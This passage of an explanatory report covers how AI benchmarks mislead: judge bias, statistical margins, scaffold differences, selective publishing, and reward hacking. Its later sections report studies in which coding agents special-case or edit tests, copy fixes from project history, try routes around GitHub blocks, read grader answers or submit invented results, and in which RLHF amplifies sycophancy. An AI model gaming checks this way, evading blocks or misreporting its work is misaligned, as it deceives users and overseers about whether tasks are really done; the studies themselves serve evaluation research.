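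An adjusted rating isn't always fairer. A longer answer may win because it includes a step the user needed, and the adjustment can remove some of the credit for that. The adjustment also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone, or for the advantage a developer gains by privately testing several variants and publishing the best (see the next section). If a model leads only before the adjustment, its lead probably depends on presentation, and a buyer who wants short answers should give that lead little weight.

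### When a judge is good enough

A model judge is good enough if its errors are too small to change the decision. One that favours markdown may still separate a very weak model from a strong one, but it can't settle a two-point difference between models that format their answers differently. For matters of taste, a sensible standard is that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For factual or mathematical work, the judge should be tested on questions with known answers rather than against human preferences.

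A buyer should ask for the following evidence:

- the judge's exact version and instructions, with raw agreement and kappa calculated on the same comparisons and a statement of how ties were counted;
- the same two figures for pairs of human raters;
- results with the answers in both orders, and with length and formatting matched;
- at least five repeated runs, as Ayyagari recommends, and a second judge from a different developer;
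- results on one benchmark of preferences and one of correctness, as Norman and colleagues recommend;
- the scores of an empty reply and of a reply designed to mislead the judge.

A judge that passes all these checks may still do badly on the buyer's own material. Two people can label 200 of the buyer's comparisons in a few days. If the judge agrees with them about 80% of the time, the standard error of that rate is just under three percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two good ones.

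## Comparing two scores on a leaderboard

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes. A system that solves 80% of 500 tasks might solve 78% or 83% of another 500 tasks of the same kind. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.8 percentage points for 80% on 500 tasks. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or ±3.5 points.

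### Whether a six-point rise is real

In the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the two systems had attempted separate samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, or 2.6 points. The rise would be 6.0 points with a margin of error of ±5.1, so it is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

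Both systems attempted essentially the same tasks, though, so a sharper comparison is possible. A task that both systems solve, or both fail, says nothing about which is better. Suppose the new system alone solves *b* tasks and the old one alone solves *c*. The difference in score is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

A rise of six points on 500 tasks means *b* is 30 larger than *c*. If *b* is 50 and *c* is 20, the margin is ±3.2 points. If *b* is 101 and *c* is 71, roughly as expected if the two systems' results were independent, the margin is ±5.1 again. Good systems tend to fail the same hard tasks, so the paired margin is usually smaller than the unpaired one.

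*SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested the model Kimi K3 on the same 642 tasks with two scaffolds, OpenCode and Pi. The model solved 17 tasks only with OpenCode and 6 only with Pi, so it scored 1.7 points higher with OpenCode. The margin of error on that difference is ±1.9 points if the runs are treated as separate samples and ±1.5 if they are paired by task, so only the paired test detects a difference.

That result was one of nine comparisons, however. With a 5% significance threshold, nine independent comparisons of equally good systems would produce at least one apparent difference 37% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and Kimi's result is no longer significant after that correction. The problem is much worse on a leaderboard, where 30 entries make 435 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano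 Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which set out the paired method for language models, also gives formulas for results that are not independent. Running 500 tasks five times does not produce 2,500 independent results, because a task that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the others. Accounting for this can make the standard error more than three times as large, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations. Repeated runs are still useful, because one model's score can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models.

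### One model, 70% or 100%

A difference between two scores can be far too large for chance and still come from the set-ups used rather than the models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. It did so only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, a figure from the benchmark's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

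ARC Prize had published a fuller comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapter | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, adapter |
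|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter, but it changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold. Even at maximum effort, the model scores 34 points lower with the standard scaffold than with the adapter and no reasoning effort. The standard scaffold therefore seems to test, in large part, how well a model keeps notes.

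ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use these features, so the higher score is a fair guide to how well a product that uses them will perform.

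Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other can mislead. OpenAI advertised 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and many reports compared this with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard scaffold. TNW admits that it published this comparison itself. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. A better scaffold can also raise the scores of other developers' models. With one built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level.

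### Conditions that have to match

Scaffold and effort are two of the six conditions to check before comparing scores.

| Condition | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Inkling resolved 84.1% of the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tasks with Pi and 91.6% with OpenCode |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum on ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold |
| Attempts | Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred |
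| Time and cost limits | Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tasks and failed 13 of them, as many as separated it from GPT-6 Astra |
| Network access | Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor restricted the web and removed the project history |
| Task subset | GPT-6 Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 points on all 642 *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tasks and by 31 on the 51 hardest |

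The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) deals with the first condition by running every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. It also fixes the hardware, allows 100 minutes per task and blocks GitHub. Using the same setup for every model can reverse a ranking. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. With Terminus-2, CAIS measured 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 56.7% for Opus 4.6.

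A shared scaffold may suit one developer's models better than another's. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, its score rose to 54.7%, and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. GPT-5.4 in Codex is two points behind Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, a gap too small to show which is better on 731 tasks. A buyer who plans to use Codex should give more weight to the Codex score, while someone studying the models themselves needs results from several scaffolds.

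The scaffold's effect on scores also varies a lot by model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, switching between three scaffolds changed Kimi K3's score by at most 1.7 points and GLM-5.3's by about one. But Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (units of text) per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. That difference would matter more than 1.7 points to most people paying for the model.

### The launch tables of September 2026

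Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released models in the first days of September 2026, and each published a DeepSWE score: 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) shows that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment. The companies tested their own models in set-ups they only partly disclosed, and took many of their competitors' figures from public leaderboards or one another's announcements.

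Quoting a published score is reasonable if the conditions are the same. Marie objects when a company tunes the set-up for its new model but uses older results or lower reasoning settings for its rivals. On AutomationBench, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus leads in both tables, but a reader who compared Anthropic's figure for Opus with Meta's figure for Sol could conclude that Sol was about 20 points better.

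Some figures also changed after publication. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI altered five metrics on its launch page. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench doubled to 11.5%, which reflected a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluation scores vary by a few points with the model version, the scaffold and the run. By that standard, the DeepSWE scores are too close to rank Muse Spark, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini.

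### Publishing the best of many results

Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score through luck, as the first section explained, and the inflation grows with the number of versions. If the versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores will average about 2.0 standard errors above the true level, and the highest of 50 about 2.2. With a true success rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the highest of 27 scores would average about 83.6%.

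In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) recorded which anonymous models appeared on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The site let developers test variants privately and did not require them to publish every score. The study found no academic laboratory testing variants this way.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much ratings differ by chance by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, to LMArena. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that each rating has a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can use that noise to its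 advantage by publishing only the higher of two ratings.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. LMArena replies that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A margin of error of 21 points, like that of the Aya copies, implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain roughly 21 points by luck. More votes would reduce this gain. Luck therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several closely ranked models but not to make a mediocre model look like a leading one.

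LMArena also argues that the error disappears as new users vote on the released model. New votes do correct for luck, but if the old votes still count, halving the error takes as many new votes as old ones. Private testing can also find a variant that voters really prefer, which LMArena regards as a benefit.

Fresh votes can't remove the other advantage the study describes, access to data. Every variant on the site collects users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the team trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and a model judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. Several members of the team work at Cohere,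 which competes with the companies that benefited, and the Arena's operators have an interest in defending their ranking.

The site, now called Arena, has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. A developer that publishes a score early must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. The tuned version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard would not have met this condition. The study also counted 205 models that the site had removed without notice, and the site now keeps a public list of retired models.

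Developers may still test several variants privately, with no fixed limit on the number, and they don't have to publish all the results. The study had recommended requiring full publication and limiting the number of variants, and suggested a maximum of three at a time. Readers of the leaderboard can therefore see that a score is preliminary, but not how many other variants the developer tested.

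### Who submits to the SWE-bench leaderboards

Selection is harder to measure on SWE-bench, where teams submit results for their own systems and nobody records the results they don't submit. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined all 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard and 79 on the Lite leaderboard up to September 2025. Companies submitted 74 of the Verified entries, universities 42, and partnerships between the two, including university spin-offs, 13. Small companies accounted for 33, and many entries were linked to a product on sale. A high rank is free advertising for a start-up, which gives it a strong reason to submit only its best run.

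Many submitters disclose too little for anyone to reproduce their results. The code was closed for 51 of the 133 Verified entries, including the leader, which scored 76.8%, while the best open entry scored 75.2%. On Lite, the submitters of nine entries did not reveal which language model they used. Martinez and Franch caution that the product a company sells isn't necessarily the system it tested.

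Entries that name the same model can still have very different scores. Fourteen Lite entries used only GPT-4o, with a median score of 28.8% and a top score of 39.3%. These teams had different scaffolds and submitted at different times, so a buyer who picks the model from the top entry may get a much lower success rate with their own software.

### What a usable score report states

- the exact version of the model, the reasoning effort and the scaffold, and whether customers can buy that combination
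- the release of the benchmark, the number of tasks, and any tasks left out
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is their average or the best of them
- the limits on time, turns and spending, and what the run cost
- what the agent could reach on the network
- the standard error, and for any claim that one system beats another, the number of tasks that only one of them solved
- how many variants and settings the developer tried before choosing this result
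- where each competitor's score came from, and under which of these conditions

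## How training on test results changes coding agents

Developers train coding agents on tasks with the same parts as SWE-bench: an issue, a copy of the project and hidden tests. A wrong solution that passes the tests raises the score in an evaluation, but in training it also makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions.

### One round of training

In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The grader runs the hidden tests on each patch and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The training program then compares each reward with the average for that task. It adjusts the model to make the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely.

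In GRPO, a widely used version of this method, the push on attempt *i* depends on its *advantage*,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at fixing a bug, earning a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Two attempts fix the bug, three special-case the test by recognising its input and returning the expected answer, and 15 fail. The mean reward is 0.25, so each of the five passing attempts is 0.75 above it. The reward is the same for a fix and a special case, so three fifths of the reinforcement goes to special-casing. Each failing attempt is 0.25 below the mean, even if only one line was wrong.

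If a better test caught the special-casing, the mean would fall to 0.10. The two real fixes would then be 0.90 above the mean and the three tricks 0.10 below it, so training would discourage the tricks.

Training with the weaker test can still make the model better at fixing bugs. If training multiplies both kinds of passing attempt by the same factor until every attempt passes, real fixes rise from 10% to 40% of attempts and special-casing rises from 15% to 60%. The developer sees a gain of 75 percentage points, of which 30 come from real fixes. In practice the ratio between the two will shift, for example because one trick may work on many tasks while each bug needs its own fix.

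### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such false passes in data that developers had already used. One set contains 5,016 attempts that the SWE-smith project selected because they passed the tests, then used to train a coding model by imitation. Rajan took 873 whose patches differed from the reference fix and ran each patch alongside that fix. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. That figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the verdicts of two reviewing models. No person labelled any of the cases.

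One of the wrong fixes skips a check whenever the text `root[4]['b'][2]` appears, the exact path the test uses. Another detects the random numbers the test generates and looks up the answers in a table. A third drops the security checks from a login service. The same procedure classified 5.4% of the attempts in R2E-Gym, another training set, as wrong, and 2.3% of those in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces.

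A model may learn to cheat even if little of its training data shows cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that they could either solve or pass by changing the test program. Models learned to cheat from imitation training even when only a small fraction of the examples contained cheating.

The tests would also let through many more wrong patches than these data contain. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that passed the tests but behaved differently from the human fix. It succeeded on 22.4% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. (The first version of the study reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three tasks the supposed exploit was the human fix.) Both models saw part of the human fix, which a model in training would not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. Some of these patches may also be acceptable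 alternatives, but the same tests still become less safe to train on as the model improves.

### Training on repaired tasks

Tests that reject correct work also give the wrong training signal. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set built from GitHub issues. Two families of models examined each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. A fault counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks that reached this stage, 55% had such a fault. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 suspect assertions by hand and agreed on 33, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

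Some of these faults have almost no effect on training. If the tests reject every attempt, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. In a sample of the original data, 74% of the tasks the model never solved were faulty in this way, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Faulty tasks do more harm when the model sometimes solves them. In one task, from the data library pandas, the issue asks for a warning when a user passes in data in an outdated way, but doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two used that sentence and passed, while four failed only because their wording differed, so training rewarded recall of the original text. In a task from the testing library moto, the tests also require a second feature that the issue never mentions. Thirty of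 40 attempts did what the issue asked but earned no reward. The only attempt to earn one did more than was asked.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on several sets of 512 tasks. The sets were about equally difficult, except for an easier one that excluded never-solved tasks. The percentages are the share of attempts that resolved a task on benchmarks from other projects.

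| Training data | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original tasks. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the differences have standard errors of about 1.4 points, so neither is conclusive alone. But averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the data made no difference. The common shortcut of dropping tasks the model never solves gave no such gain because it leaves the more harmful faults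 in place.

About a quarter of the passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong. To see whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. The added tests made no detectable difference to the final scores, and the model barely improved at passing them. When the model trained without the added tests, the share of passing patches that those tests would have rejected stayed at about 19%. This fits the simple example above, where special-casing made up three fifths of the passes both before and after training.

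*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared weaker and stronger tests more directly by training models on 250 short Python problems with either about three or 105 tests per problem, keeping everything else the same. Rajan reports that the resulting models' scores on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points.

Neither experiment shows that false passes are harmless. SWE-bench Verified and Pro also accept some wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer of them would not necessarily score higher. Both experiments were also small compared with the training of a leading model, which has far more opportunity to discover a way to pass tests with wrong code. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, though, tests that rejected correct work seem to have done more damage than tests that accepted wrong work.

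### Poolside's suspicious weekend

Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the SWE-Bench Pro score of Poolside's coding model Laguna M.1 jumped by 20% to about 64% over one weekend of reinforcement learning. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump.

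The agent had been searching the project's history, which still contained later changes. In one run, it searched the whole history for the function name `ensure_type`, found the change that fixed the issue and displayed it in full. The team removed the later history, but the agent then tried to copy the project from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it tried package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), when the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, blocked certain GitHub actions, agents also tried other commands to get around the block.

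Adams and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent not to cheat by using online solutions or copying from the project's history. With this instruction, a version of the model that was especially prone to cheating cheated less but did not stop. They conclude that rewarding only the outcome is no longer enough, and are developing model judges to detect cheating so that training can penalise it.

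The benchmark hadn't changed over the weekend, so the training had evidently changed the agent's behaviour. Adams and colleagues don't say whether the training tasks had the same leak. The agent may have learned to copy fixes because copying them earned rewards, or it may have become better at searching in general and applied that skill to the benchmark.

### Tests that separate passing from solving

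An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish a trick from a fix if both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by changing tests so that they contradict the task. For instance, a function should count certain integers between 10 and 20 and return 2, but the altered test expects 3. The agents can see and edit the tests. They are told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes must have broken its instructions.

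GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value in the tests was wrong. When the tests contained both the right value and a contradictory one, it passed 54%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied tricks, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or counting calls to a function and changing the answer on the second call. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

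*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses only tasks that an honest agent can complete. Agents write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, and hidden tests check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

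Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger on larger programs, and in the worst cases an agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers instead of a compiler.

Weaker models had larger gaps on SpecBench, which appears to contradict the ImpossibleBench result. However, a weak model may test each feature honestly and still fail to make them work together, and SpecBench counts that failure as reward hacking. The gap is a good measure of how much passing tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't measure how often the agent cheated.

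*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) avoids this problem by recording what the agent does. It gave 13 models office-like technical tasks with an honest solution and a possible shortcut. In one task, the agent must find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder of the grader's own data, opened it and copied the answers in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model. It read the program that checks submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

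Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

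All 13 models used shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, so the absence of shortcuts on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model won't use them on hard ones. Restricting file access and checking the work more strictly cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that the models completed correctly hardly changed.

These models are now old. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports results for newer models on SWE-Bench Pro, where violations fell sharply from one version to the next. It counted violations in 36 of 49 tasks (73%) for Claude Fable 5, but in only 4 of 36 (11%) for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, violations fell from 71 of 104 tasks (68%) for GPT-5.6 Sol to none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer therefore can't assume that a new model behaves like the one it replaces, whether the old one behaved well or badly.

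### Where the habit comes from

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) argues that agents learn to look for answers because their training environments leak them. Gui had nine models attempt each of 20 hard tasks three times. The tasks came from three large projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, and none were taken from public benchmarks. The network was off and each project's history contained no later changes, so the models could not look up the fixes.

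All the models except Claude Opus 4.8 tried to recover an answer. They typically began by working on the task honestly and searched for an existing answer when they got stuck. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working on a Linux networking bug, reasoned that this was probably a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere in the project's files. It searched for deleted changes, tried to reach the Linux website and scanned the disk for another copy of the code before settling on its own plan. No model tried to recover an answer on two of the tasks, which were among the easier ones.

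Gui's counts include some behaviour that could be innocent. A programmer working on Linux might well list the system's installed libraries, and Gui accepts this explanation for one task about a build failure. The study included no GPT or Qwen models and involved no training.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent can't know an environment is sealed until it has looked, so searching where there is nothing to find could come from a learned habit or from a capable agent trying every available route. Jain's result for Opus 4.8 is also hard to reconcile with Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer behave this way. When the routes were open, the model retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs.

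If agents use whatever is allowed, clear instructions should change their behaviour. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on two coding benchmarks. With an ordinary prompt, the models tried a shortcut in 55% to 91% of runs, and cutting off the network made little difference to how often they tried. When the prompt told them to work out their own solution and listed the forbidden sources, the rate fell to between 1% and 14%. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, this instruction lowered the SWE-bench Multilingual score from 89.6% to 76.9%, exactly as much as cutting off the network did.

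In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of short programming problems with contradictory tests when told to "pass all tests", but on only 1% when told to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench version, letting the agent hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Some agents may not realise that a shortcut is forbidden. When the UK government's AI Security Institute asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, possibly because they had misunderstood what was allowed. But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents took shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks in 57.1% of runs, often after recognising that the result was invalid. A prompt that stressed validity reduced the rate by only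 6.2 percentage points.

There is also substantial evidence that training affects how often models use exploits. In Thaman's study, R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Both started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) links reinforcement learning for reasoning to a 301% relative rise in exploits in coding environments, compared with 43% in other environments. It also cites Anthropic's explanation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests partly because its training had rewarded this.

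The effect doesn't appear in every model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry the behaviour from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more easily in imitation training.

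The two explanations are compatible. Most likely, training makes agents commonly fall back on searching for answers when honest work stalls, and instructions determine how often they do it. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, leaving the accepted fix in the project's history for one copy and removing it for the other. They would then give both copies hard new tasks in a sealed environment, with and without an instruction to work independently. If Gui is right, the copy trained with the fix available should search for answers far more often, whereas if capable agents search anyway, both copies should search about equally often.

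Nobody seems to have published this experiment. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes closest in design because its two versions differ in only one respect, but it varied the strength of the tests and gave the model no answer to find. Poolside's team is well placed to run the experiment because they know how to remove the leak and have a model that learned to search during training.

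## How preference rankings and right-or-wrong marking change answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no test suite, so developers train on preferences instead. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which reply they would choose. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose flattering replies, the reward model will score flattery higher.

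### How training enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a model more *sycophantic*, meaning readier to agree with a user who is wrong. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of a reply *y* is proportional to

π₀(*y*) · e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is its probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes.

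Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user, and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. The model then agrees 54% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just under 3%, so the bias increases false agreement most where the model already gave both responses often.

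Generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect, even without further training. When optimisation is strong, the average reward can also be misleading, because a few flattering replies with very high rewards may outweigh many decent corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

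### What voters and judges reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured the bias towards agreeable replies in real votes. They took 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim, and had a model rate how far each reply agreed with it. The model rated both replies equally in about half the comparisons. In the rest, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time.

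Some of the preference for agreement is deserved, since a good reply agrees with a true claim. But in Arena votes, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 percentage points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, against 8.6 points overall. In Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries, the margin on such claims was −2.3 points. The bias therefore depends on who votes and what they think they are judging. The agreeable reply in an Arena vote may also have won for other reasons, since the two replies usually come from different models.

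Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using rewards from judge models. The judges' instructions either stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy or played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions stressed these values. The team had picked them because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. The effect is modest, and an ordinary set of instructions might not produce it.

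The evidence on how preference training affects confidence is less direct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn the same preference. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four families of open models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. This fits the argument, but Moon compared released versions rather than running controlled training, and measured the probabilities models gave to answer options, not how confident their wording was.

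### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared to be second on Chatbot Arena when it was released in April 2025, but the rating of 1417 was for a different model. Meta's announcement credited the rating to "an experimental chat version", as the programmer Willison noted in a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and that LMArena was changing its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to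 AiNews.

Meta had disclosed part of this. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the customised model had "Experimental" in its name and that the Arena didn't specifically forbid such models. But Meta didn't explain that the result was for a different model from the one people could download.

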